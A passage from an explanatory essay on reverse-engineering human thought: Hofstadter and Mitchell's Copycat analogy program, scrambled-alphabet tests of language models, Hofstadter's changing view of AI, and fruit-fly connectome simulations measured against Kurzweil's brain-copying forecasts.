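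The same reversal applied to *ijk* would give *hjk*, which Hofstadter and Mitchell (2012) call "downright bizarre" in *The Copycat Project*, because there is no reason to read *ijk* backwards. So the test requires subtlety as well as suppleness, since a program that always reversed strings would fail as badly as one that never did.

### How Copycat works

Copycat works in an area called the Workspace, which at first holds only the three strings. The program gradually adds structure to them. It can bond neighbouring letters that are identical or successive in the alphabet, group bonded letters, and build a bridge between a letter or group in one string and its counterpart in another.

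The concepts for these structures come from a network called the Slipnet. It has about 60 nodes, including the letters, "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". The length of the link between two nodes represents how far apart the concepts are, and it can change during a run. Many links have a concept as their label, such as "opposite" for the links between "left" and "right" and between "successor" and "predecessor". If the program finds one pair of opposites in a problem, the "opposite" node becomes active and all the links with that label shrink together. The program can then more easily substitute any of those concepts for its partner, a substitution Hofstadter and Mitchell call slippage. They gave each concept a fixed depth. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter *a*, and deep concepts stay active longer once the program has found a use for them.

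Small pieces of code called codelets do all the building. One might propose a bond between two letters, another estimate how well the bond fits with what is already there, and a third build it. Each waiting codelet has an urgency, and the program picks the next one at random, favouring more urgent ones. If it always ran the most urgent codelet, it would never try unlikely ideas. Mitchell compares this to working out why a car has made a clacking noise and won't start. You should consider a worn timing belt first, but you should also be able to consider that a neighbour cut the belt, though only if something points to it.

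The last part is a number called temperature, which runs from 100 down to 0. It is high when the program has found little order in the strings and falls as the structures begin to fit together. It also controls how random the program's choices are. If one object deserves twice as much attention as another, a codelet is twice as likely to pick it at a middling temperature. At a high temperature the two are almost equally likely to be picked, and at a low one the codelet nearly always picks the more deserving object. The program therefore explores widely at first and narrows its search as it finds more order.

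### One run from *xyz* to *wyz*

*The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, a 1989 conference paper by Mitchell and Hofstadter, follows a single run on this problem. Codelets start with the obvious steps, bonding the letters of *abc* as successors and building a bridge from *c* to *z* because both are rightmost, and the temperature drops to 76. Soon the program has grouped *xyz* as a rising sequence like *abc*, matched every letter to the one below it, and written the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". With the temperature almost at zero, the program tries to apply the rule but can't, because *z* has no successor.

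The failure sends the temperature back to 100, so the program breaks existing structures easily and can try unlikely ones. The failure also activates the node for *z*, and activation spreads to "last in the alphabet" and then to "first in the alphabet", two concepts that had played no part until then. After some failed repairs, a codelet proposes a bridge between *a* and *z*, which requires "leftmost" to slip to "rightmost" and "first" to slip to "last". In most runs the program never builds this bridge or soon destroys it, but in this run the bridge survives. It leads the program to regroup *xyz* as a sequence that runs backward through the alphabet from right to left, and the temperature drops to 60 and keeps falling. With these slippages, the original rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the program prints *wyz*.

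In 1989 Copycat rarely found the answer *wyz*. It more often gave *xyd*, *yyz* (change the leftmost letter to its successor) or *xyz* unchanged. *Competing Models of Analogy* (Burns and Holyoak, 1994) reports that by 1993 *xyd* was still the most common answer but *wyz* had moved up to second place. The program shows the same pattern on *mrrjjj*. Mitchell reports that in 1,000 runs it produced the obvious *mrrkkk* 705 times and *mrrjjjj* only 42 times. The second answer depends on seeing that the groups have lengths 1, 2 and 3, so the last should grow to 4. This rare answer was better by the program's own measure of how well everything fits together, called temperature, on which lower is better. Its average final temperature was 21, against 43 for *mrrkkk*.

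Speed had very little to do with these results. A faster computer would produce *wyz* sooner, but not more often. In a run on *mrrjjj* that Mitchell describes, the program found a rule for the change from *abc* to *abd*, replaced it with a worse one and then returned to the first. It had used only 480 codelets by that point. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions every second, although a codelet and a chess position aren't the same unit of work.

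### How much of the insight was Copycat's

Copycat is a case of reverse engineering human cognition, though not the kind Kurzweil had in mind. Hofstadter and Mitchell based it on how people perceive and solve these problems, and aimed to model thought at a level above neurons. On one problem, *kji*, its answers resemble people's quite closely. Burns and Holyoak report that its most common answers were *kjh*, *kjj* and *lji*, the same three that college students favoured.

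But Hofstadter and Mitchell chose the program's concepts, linked "first" to "last" as opposites, and gave deep concepts their advantage because they had noticed that such concepts often lead to good answers. They also made the program focus on the letter that caused a dead end. Nobody scripted the steps to *wyz*, and the program usually answered *xyd* instead, but it could only recombine what its designers had given it. It also learned nothing from one run to the next, because every run started from the same state.

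Copycat could work only with the alphabet. It had no information about the shapes or sounds of letters, or the words they spell, and it was built on the assumption that the example always changed exactly one letter. Mitchell conceded in 2001 that nobody had yet shown that such a system would work on realistic situations, which need far more concepts. Related programs that made analogies between objects on a café table or designed letters on a grid were also limited to toy worlds.

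Ferguson (1998), defending a rival program called SME, rejected a central claim of the theory behind Copycat, that building a description of a situation and matching it to another are one inseparable process. Burns and Holyoak answered Mitchell's criticisms of Holyoak's program, ACME, by running it on letter strings with only the concepts that Copycat had. It produced the common answers for the string *kji*, and also *kjl*, which people occasionally give but which nobody had reported from Copycat. This is fair evidence against the claim that Copycat was uniquely flexible, but it is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters adjusted ACME to get two answers that Copycat reached without such help. They set ACME to favour matching the start of one string with the end of the other to get *lji*, and deleted some of its information to get *kjj*.

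### Language models and scrambled alphabets

Thirty years later, Keith Holyoak and Melanie Mitchell disagreed again, this time over language models. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave letter-string problems to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and to students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Both had to copy changes such as moving a letter forward or back, removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled string. The harder problems added up to three complications, such as doubled letters, reversed order or numbers in place of letters. GPT-3 had no special training for the task and had not been given a Slipnet or a list of useful concepts, yet it scored higher than the students overall. Both did worse on problems with more complications.

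GPT-3 had read an enormous amount of text with the alphabet in its usual order, and probably some discussions of Copycat, which may have helped it solve the analogies. Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested this in 2024 by printing an alphabet with some letters swapped and asking for analogies based on it. If *e* and *m* trade places, then *m* follows *d* and *e* follows *l*. Changing *abcd* to *abcm* now replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, and the matching change to *ijkl* gives *ijke*. Anyone who reverts to the ordinary alphabet will answer *ijkm*. Lewis and Mitchell rearranged as many as 20 letters, and in some problems replaced letters with symbols.

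People did about as well as before, while the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. The models could usually name the next letter in the new alphabet when asked directly, so they had not simply misread it. In a longer paper, Lewis and Mitchell found that the gap shrank on more complicated problems, where people did badly too.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the scrambled problems test something besides analogy. A solver has to find each letter's place in an unfamiliar alphabet and count along it, and language models of that period were known to be bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it solved the scrambled problems about as well as people did.

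GPT-4 used code to do the counting, but it still had to work out which relation to look for and write a program that applied it in the new alphabet. A model that had only memorised *abc* problems could not have done that. But people managed without a computer, and a small change that gave them no trouble made the models do badly without code. By the definition of suppleness used here, the models of 2023 had some, but much less than their scores on the ordinary alphabet suggested.

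Many of the models that have replaced these work step by step in writing, so they can count along a strange alphabet, and we can't judge them by GPT-3's failures. The first such models could still fail on altered problems, however. In 2025 Giacomo Camposampiero and colleagues tested two of them on text versions of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver finds the rule that governs a grid of figures. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6 per cent on the standard set to 17.0 per cent on a harder one, and DeepSeek's R1 fell from 80.6 to 23.2 per cent. The harder set had larger grids and a wider range of values, and added irrelevant details and uncertainty about what the figures were. Because so much changed at once, we can't attribute the whole drop to rigidity. Both models are also well behind those of late 2026.

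### Neurons for the tipping point

Test scores do not show whether a model represents a relation separately from the things it relates. Hofstadter and Mitchell had reason to think that neural networks could not do this. They argued that one concept can slip into another only by jumping from one definite core to another, and that networks which spread a concept over many units have no such cores.

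Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, looked for separate relations inside Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese model with 27 billion weights. He studied patterns that recur in many fields, such as the tipping point, where a system holds steady and then changes abruptly at a threshold. Nordfors gave the model a short text, for example on the collapse of an ecosystem, and asked it to name the pattern and the subject. He then set a group of neurons to zero and asked again. Each group held 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4 per cent of the total.

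Silencing the tipping-point group stopped the model from naming the tipping point but not the subject. Silencing the subject's group had the opposite effect. Silencing the same number of random neurons changed neither answer. The same tipping-point group worked on texts about ecology, politics, computer networks, cell biology and research funding. Nordfors reports similar results for three other patterns, including some texts in Chinese and Japanese. Most of the neurons serve many purposes, and only the group as a whole is specific to a pattern. If the result holds up, a relation can be separable without the kind of core that Hofstadter and Mitchell thought it needed.

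Nordfors calls the study a proof of existence, which is about right, but even that claim needs care because he wrote the test texts and then chose which cases to show. Silencing a pattern's neurons removed the pattern from most of the texts. It less often preserved the subject as well, and he shows the cases where it did. He gives no success rate and does not explain how he found the groups of neurons, though he released them so that others can repeat the test.

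Some of the printed answers also don't fit the summary neatly. With the tipping-point neurons silenced, the model named the pattern in the ecosystem text as the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of incompetent people to overrate themselves, and called the subject "Ecological Nonsense". Nordfors counts the subject as preserved, but it looks more as if the model could no longer make sense of the passage. Before any silencing, the model described two "winner takes all" texts as "competitive exclusion" and "network effects", the standard terms in ecology and in economics. Those are good answers, but they don't show that the model recognized the two cases as alike.

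Nordfors's larger claim is that this arrangement of patterns and subjects is the mechanism of a language model's intelligence, but the experiments fall far short of supporting it. None of them tested whether the model could solve analogies, reason, plan or prove anything with the neurons silenced. Nordfors points out that in his earlier work the models that made the best analogies also answered expert questions best, but general ability could explain both. He also reports that the smallest models have learned the patterns as well as the largest. If the patterns were the mechanism, small models should think roughly as well as large ones, only with less knowledge. Nordfors accepts that consequence, but he would need to test it on problems where lack of knowledge is not the obstacle.

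### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter had more reason than most to resist the idea that predicting text could produce fluid thought. In 2022 he described in The Economist how he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 absurd questions and received confident, absurd replies. He concluded that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes", only a vast amount of absorbed text.

A year later, in the podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he told Kim that it is traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had grown up with computers that a single typing error could stop, and had expected that making such rigid machines act fluidly would take hundreds of years. Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate, answered hard questions in ordinary language and even wrote poetry.

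He also argued from his long-held view that symbols mean something when they track things in the world consistently over time. The random sentences his own program produced in the 1960s failed that test. Chatbots still made terrible mistakes, and he had seen one "prove" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which fails at *n* = 1. But most of what they wrote was now coherent enough that he felt obliged to grant it meaning. If there is meaning, he reasoned, there are ideas, and if there are ideas there is thinking, and with thinking comes some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew how far down the slope the machines were.

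Hofstadter's change of view was less sudden than the two statements suggest. Mitchell's 2019 book on AI opens with him telling a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified, partly because a program's imitations of Chopin had fooled musicians. He has not returned to his earlier view. In June 2025 he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that all of today's AI frightened him, and that a Singularity, an explosion of intelligence that changes everything, was "very possible". He would not give a date, but he had once written an essay asking who "we" would be in 2493, later changed the year to 2093, and was now wondering about 2033.

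Hofstadter's testimony deserves some weight because he spent decades studying the quality in dispute. It is also more believable because he was giving up a position that he had defended in public and plainly wished were true.

Hofstadter's new view is still an impression, not a measurement. He described no controlled test of the newer models, and he said that by 2025 cognitive science was only a small part of what he did. One of his reasons was also partly mistaken. He was amazed that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, but a language model's output becomes part of its next input, which creates a loop. His step from thinking to consciousness concerns experience, which no analogy test can measure. He had also been wrong about chess, and wrong by centuries about fluid machines, which makes his reversal striking but his judgment less reliable.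 His change of mind is good evidence that an expert's sense of what computers could never do was unreliable, but much weaker evidence about how flexible any particular model is. The scrambled-alphabet tests are better evidence of that flexibility or its limits.

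## Copying the brain from wiring maps

Hofstadter and Mitchell based Copycat on what they could observe of people solving puzzles, without modelling neurons. Kurzweil wanted to work from the brain itself, which requires a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Researchers now have complete connectomes of a worm and a fly, which they can use to test how much of an animal's behaviour a copy of its wiring reproduces.

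### Slices, scanners and microscopic robots

Kurzweil's essay in Scientific American describes several ways to map the brain's wiring. The most immediate is to freeze a brain just before death, cut it into very thin slices and record every neuron, every connection and the concentration of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. A condemned killer had already let scientists scan his body and brain, though far too coarsely for this purpose. Kurzweil also expected scanners outside the body to become sharp enough to show the connections in a living brain. If they didn't, robots small enough to travel through the capillaries could scan it from inside, though he thought they were at least a couple of decades away.

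He saw two uses for a brain scan. The first was to learn the brain's general principles. Engineers wouldn't need every connection for this, because each region is highly repetitive. He cited speech recognition as an early success, since engineers had copied the brain's first stages of sound processing. The second, more literal use was to rebuild one person's entire brain, including their memories, in a computer.

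He forecast that "by the third decade of this century" people would be able to map the brain's "computationally relevant features" completely and in detail, and recreate them in computers. He argued that this was less daunting than it sounded, pointing to the Human Genome Project. At its original pace the project would have taken thousands of years, but sequencing capacity doubled every year and it finished on time in 2003.

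### How far the maps have got

Slicing is the method that has worked for mapping the brain's wiring. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a job called proofreading.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough survey of the field, describes how far this work has got in several species. The table combines the report's account with neuron counts from its online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, and adds the fly map published in September 2026.

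| Animal | Neurons | Mapped down to single synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete nervous systems, the first in 1986 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | a female brain (2024); a male brain and nerve cord (2026) |
| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimetre of visual cortex (2025) with about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex (2024) with about 16,000 cells |

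The female fly map covers 139,255 neurons and some 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, the male map has about 166,700 neurons and includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* ("The fruit-fly Matrix is here!").

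The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the female fly's. The mouse sample contains 523 million synapses but makes up only about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain. Proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of its neurons, and in the human sample they had fully checked 104 neurons. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use brain map to predict a virtual fly's movements") that complete connectomes still existed for only a few laboratory species as of November 2026.

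The mapped cubic millimetre of human brain is about one part in 1.4 million of the whole, so a complete map is some twenty doublings away. If coverage doubled every year from 2024, as Kurzweil's comparison with the genome suggests, the map would be finished in the mid-2040s. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the survey, puts the growth in researchers' ability to gather brain data at roughly fivefold a decade since the 1980s. At that rate, coverage would double every 4.3 years and the map would take nearly ninety years. The two calculations show how much Kurzweil's date depends on the doubling time. They are not forecasts, and better software for tracing neurons could speed up the mapping a lot.

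Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The cost has halved about every five years. At $100 a neuron, a map of the human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion, as Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

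### Two large projects

Some researchers tried to simulate mammal brains before the wiring maps were available. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain. Its leader, Henry Markram, told a conference in Oxford in 2009 that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years". In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which took over related goals and had a budget of about €1 billion over a decade. The effort did not produce a working rodent brain or a human one. According to an essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025), it did produce useful tools and data, but several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

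The main barrier overall is experimental data rather than computing power, according to the survey's companion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about 10^19 operations a second, some 500 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain. Even so, teams with large clusters of graphics chips have run simplified networks approaching human scale. No map of human wiring exists, so those networks could not have had a human brain's connections, and the teams ran them to test feasibility. They are a neural version of Kurzweil's "very fast calculators". For mammals, memory and the links between chips now limit simulations more than raw speed does.

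### How much of a brain is in the genome?

Kurzweil thought the brain's design was simpler than its wiring makes it look, because the brain grows from a small genome. The genome has three billion base pairs, the paired chemical units of DNA. Each pair can take four forms and so holds two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes in Kurzweil's rounding. Much of this is repetition, and he estimated that compression would leave 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain and converted those 25 million bytes into a million lines of code.

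In an earlier exchange, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil put the compressed genome at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word took up. He estimated that listing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take a million times as much data as the genome. That is about right. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so the full list would fill about 460 trillion bytes, nearly 600,000 times the uncompressed genome. Kurzweil explained the gap by saying that the genome specifies processes that start out random and then organise themselves.

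The biologist PZ Myers attacked the argument in August 2010, after press reports of a talk by Kurzweil. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he argued that the brain's design isn't in the genome. The genome holds a set of molecular tools and some conditional rules for using them, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," wrote Myers, who saw the whole process of development as the program.

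One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would get about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. It helps to regulate how cells multiply, but biologists learned this by changing one protein and measuring what happened to others, and could not have worked it out from the sequence. Myers also predicted that nobody would be able to derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence by 2020. He was right, although DeepMind's AlphaFold program learned to predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences that year.

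Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed deriving a brain from a genome. He had argued that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment, in answer to people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain's structure is repetitive. One module of four neuron types recurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum, he said, and a more complex one about a billion times in the cortex. He also said that his prediction was two decades, not 2020 as the press had reported.

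Myers still rejected the argument in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), comparing it to counting the transistors in an Intel chip and announcing how little information it takes to produce Microsoft Word and every computer game. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each neuron has its own shape and connections, and that these differences matter. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* found Myers too harsh but sided with him on the biology. It argued that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. For example, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language.

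Kurzweil was right that a short recipe can produce something enormous, as AlphaZero's did. But AlphaZero's judgement came from 44 million games, and nobody could have got it by measuring the recipe. Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes likewise leaves out the chemistry a genome needs to work, as well as the body and the childhood. Even if a short program for growing a mind exists, knowing that it is short isn't enough to find it. At best, the argument supports Turing's plan to build a child's mind and teach it. It gives little support to scanning an adult's brain, which holds all the detail that growth and experience have added.

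### Turing's thousand years

Another way to avoid mapping everything would be to infer the brain's program from what people do. Turing gave a reason to doubt this in 1950. He thought that even if a machine follows fixed laws, observing it may not reveal enough to predict its behaviour within a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". His example was a small program that worked with numbers on the Manchester computer. Later writers went further and argued that nobody will infer a detailed model of the brain in any practical length of time, a claim they call Turing's wager.

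Turing's wager concerns what can be learned about a machine by watching it from outside, whereas a scan shows what is inside. A printout of the Manchester computer's memory would have revealed Turing's program at once, but a connectome reveals much less about how a brain works, as two experiments on flies show.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the female fly map. They made every neuron identical except for its connections. Each one has a voltage, v, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an input, g, which fades quickly:

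dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Time is in milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52. Shortly afterwards, the input g of every neuron it connects to changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them. The input rises if the firing neuron is excitatory and falls if it is inhibitory. The researchers determined which type each neuron was from a prediction of the neurotransmitter it uses. Under these equations, a single spike must arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

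Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the 0.275, and took all the other constants from earlier work on flies. They chose 0.275 so that strong sugar signals would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis, the feeding tube that a hungry fly extends when it tastes sugar.

The model's neurons don't fire until the experimenter activates some of them. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a few hundred neurons at most, and MN9 fired every time. When they randomly shuffled the connection weights, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the behaviour depends on the fly's actual wiring.

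They then compared the model with living flies, using light to switch chosen neurons on or off. The model predicted that 11 of 106 cell types would make the fly lift its proboscis and that the other 95 would not. It was wrong about one of the 11 and four of the 95, so it got 101 right, but always predicting "no" would have got 92 right. Of all 164 predictions the team could check, 91 per cent were correct. Excluding this lopsided set of 106, the figure was 84 per cent.

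Some of the model's correct predictions were new to biology. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would hold back the proboscis when the sugar was weak but not fully block the response to strong sugar, and living flies behaved that way. The model also picked out the known neurons for grooming the antennae. It correctly predicted that one of two groups of touch neurons would strongly activate a key cell in that circuit and the other would not, although both connect to it directly.

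The model's neurons stay silent unless stimulated, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the model got some cells that work by inhibiting others wrong. It also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which probably signals with neuropeptides, small proteins that the model leaves out. The results also depended on treating the neurotransmitter glutamate as always inhibitory, though in flies it can also excite neurons. When the researchers treated it as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

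### Training a fly's visual system on film clips

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They fixed the wiring and used a training program to find the model's other parameters, rather than assuming that all neurons behave alike.

Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. A fly's eye is a grid of nearly identical columns, so the researchers worked out the wiring from partial maps and repeated it across 721 columns. Neurons of the same type shared a resting voltage and a reaction time, and every connection between the same two types had the same strength per synapse. That left 734 numbers to fit, compared with well over a million without the wiring map.

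The team trained the network on video clips to estimate how each part of the image was moving. They used the same general method as for other neural networks, and used no recordings from a fly's brain. A second, smaller network produced the estimate from the neurons' activity at a single instant. Because detecting motion requires comparing images over time, the modelled neurons had to make that comparison.

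The researchers trained 50 versions and compared the ten that did best with 26 earlier studies of living flies. Some neurons respond more to increases in light and others to decreases, and the models' typical prediction was right for all 32 types whose preference biologists had established. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors, called T4 and T5. When the team kept the wiring but set the 734 numbers at random, the models still got the light preferences right but predicted poorly which neurons detect motion. Training without the detailed wiring also gave poor predictions.

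Networks with identical wiring still did the same task in different ways, which is a mild form of Turing's problem. In a real fly, one kind of T4 neuron responds to upward motion. Some of the 50 models reproduced this, but in others the neuron responded to downward motion or to no direction in particular. The three groups had nearly the same average error on the task (5.297, 5.316 and 5.357). A measurement from a living fly was enough to identify the correct group.

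The method also requires someone to know what the circuit is for. Estimating the motion in a video has a correct answer and an error that a program can reduce. Nobody can write a formula for the error in what a region of human cortex does when a person notices subtle sarcasm. Skepticblog made a related point in 2010, when it called the orderly grid of the primary visual cortex the "lowest hanging fruit".

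### Fly bodies and a digital sphinx

Most of the 2026 work has focused on giving simulated brains a body. In March, a San Francisco company called Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a post on an investment blog, credits it with "91% behavior accuracy". This matches Shiu's score on his 164 predictions about circuits, so it probably doesn't measure how well the body walks. The brain model came from the female map, which doesn't include the nerve cord, so something other than mapped wiring had to turn the brain's commands into leg movements. The simulated fly also can't form memories.

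Within days of the male map's release in September, hobbyists produced demonstrations of fly brains playing Minecraft, Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code where he could find it and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies." Most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one track, made little use of what it saw and failed on other tracks. In other projects, the performance came mainly from a flexible trained program on top of the connectome.

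*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) shows how far this can go wrong. Tuthill and his colleagues connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a model of the fly's body, and trained an artificial neural network to translate signals from the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The result walked like a real fly even though worms have no legs, so its realistic walking is not evidence of how either animal works. Block used his lookup table to make the same point about conversation, but nobody could ever build that table, whereas anyone with a good graphics card might be able to build a model like this one.

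Zanichelli and colleagues similarly distinguish a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer would either remember the event or report that it had no such memory.

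A model from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia comes closer to meeting that standard. 许 describes how its builders, who presented it in November 2026, joined the fly's nerve-cord map to a detailed body, matching each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it and thousands of bristles to the neurons that sense them. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons running down from the brain were active in patterns like those in living flies. Activating those neurons made the walking model turn. The researchers thus compared activity inside the model with activity inside the animal, a check the sphinx would fail.

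### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strongly or quickly each synapse acts. Shiu and colleagues gave every synapse the same strength, while Lappalainen and colleagues had to fit the strengths by training. To test how much the missing strengths matter, Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that read handwritten digits, then tried to predict the activity of their units from the wiring and the task alone. When each unit had only 10 per cent of the possible connections, predicted and real activity correlated at 0.85. At 80 per cent, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised it above 0.9 in every case. These results are encouraging because brains are sparsely connected, but researchers still need to measure or infer the connection strengths.

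Electron microscopes also pick up very little chemistry. Brains use hundreds of chemical signals that adjust whole circuits, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them. Mitchell Kapor raised a similar point about hormones in his bet with Kurzweil. In the worm, which has 300 neurons and ten complete wiring maps, wiring alone is a poor predictor of how activity spreads.

Mapping a brain also requires killing the animal, so researchers have to record the brain's activity beforehand. Very few brains have been both recorded and mapped. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The highest figures are about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the neurons in the worm.

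For human thought, the most serious omission from wiring maps is learning. A map records the connections at one moment, but not the rules by which experience changes them. Shiu's model has fixed connections. Lappalainen's network did learn, but from an engineer's training program rather than by any rule taken from the fly. Flies can rely on a lot of inborn wiring, and Mineault notes that their brains look much alike from one fly to the next, but much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. So the method has worked best on circuits that owe little to experience, unlike the flexibility and accumulated knowledge of human thought.

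### Nothing human so far

No one has yet used a brain map to give a machine any quality of human thought. The fly models show some subtlety on a fly's scale, since they respond to the balance of sugar and bitterness and distinguish edges moving up from edges moving down. They have no suppleness, because they cannot learn from experience. The human maps cover too little of the brain for anyone to try copying human thought from them.

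Copying a brain from its wiring map may still prove possible. The worm gives the best grounds for pessimism, because there is still no convincing digital worm forty years after its first map. But its neurons are badly under-measured, so the failure may be due more to missing data than to the method. The survey's companion predicts that faithful models of animals with fewer than a million neurons will be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that human emulation will eventually happen, likely in a few decades. These are the hopes of people who work in the field and want others to fund it (Shiu, a co-author of the survey, owns shares in Eon Systems), but they are much more cautious than Kurzweil's.

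Kurzweil thought engineers could learn the brain's general principles from partial data, without a complete copy, and a missed date for the full map doesn't refute that. Physical limits are a more definite obstacle to a full copy. Zanichelli and colleagues expect them to keep researchers from recording every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. They propose learning from worms, flies and fish how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. Nobody has yet shown that rules learned from a fly will hold in a cortex shaped by decades of experience.

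## Learning from human text and choices instead of the brain

Kurzweil also had in mind a looser kind of reverse engineering, in which engineers copy the brain's working principles but not its wiring. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he proposed that nearly all thinking rests on one principle. He estimated that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contains about 300 million pattern recognisers, all of the same general kind and arranged in a hierarchy. When you read the word "apple", the lowest ones respond to curves and straight strokes, the next ones to letters, and one further up to the whole word. Signals also run downwards, so if a smudge hides the *l*, the recogniser for "apple" makes the one for *l* more likely to respond.

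Kurzweil's *How to Make a Mind* (2013), a magazine extract from the book, explains how he would educate a digital neocortex. He would start with software that could already recognise speech, print and sentence structure, then have it read the same documents repeatedly, mastering about one conceptual level each time. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel caricatured the plan as "build something that can learn, then give it stuff to learn". The philosopher Colin McGinn complained that pattern recognition explains perception but not emotion, imagination or will.

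Garfinkel's caricature has proved more accurate than Kurzweil's theory. Language models did learn by reading billions of pages, but they are neural networks rather than systems built from Kurzweil's recognisers. Neural networks did not much impress Kurzweil in 2012. He preferred simulated evolution and statistical models of sequences, which had worked well for him in speech recognition.

### What engineers took from the brain

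AI has borrowed some principles from brains, most clearly in vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one angle in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a program with stacked layers of artificial versions of both kinds of cell. Later image-recognition networks kept the layers and learned their weights through training. Kurzweil's example was Mobileye, a warning system for drivers based partly on Tomaso Poggio's model of how the brain processes images.

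Reward learning came from the psychology of animal training. The program keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from each situation. After every step it computes an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the program raises its estimate for the earlier situation. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this method in the 1980s. In 1997 neuroscientists reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much as if they were signalling δ, so in this case an existing formula helped to explain the brain.

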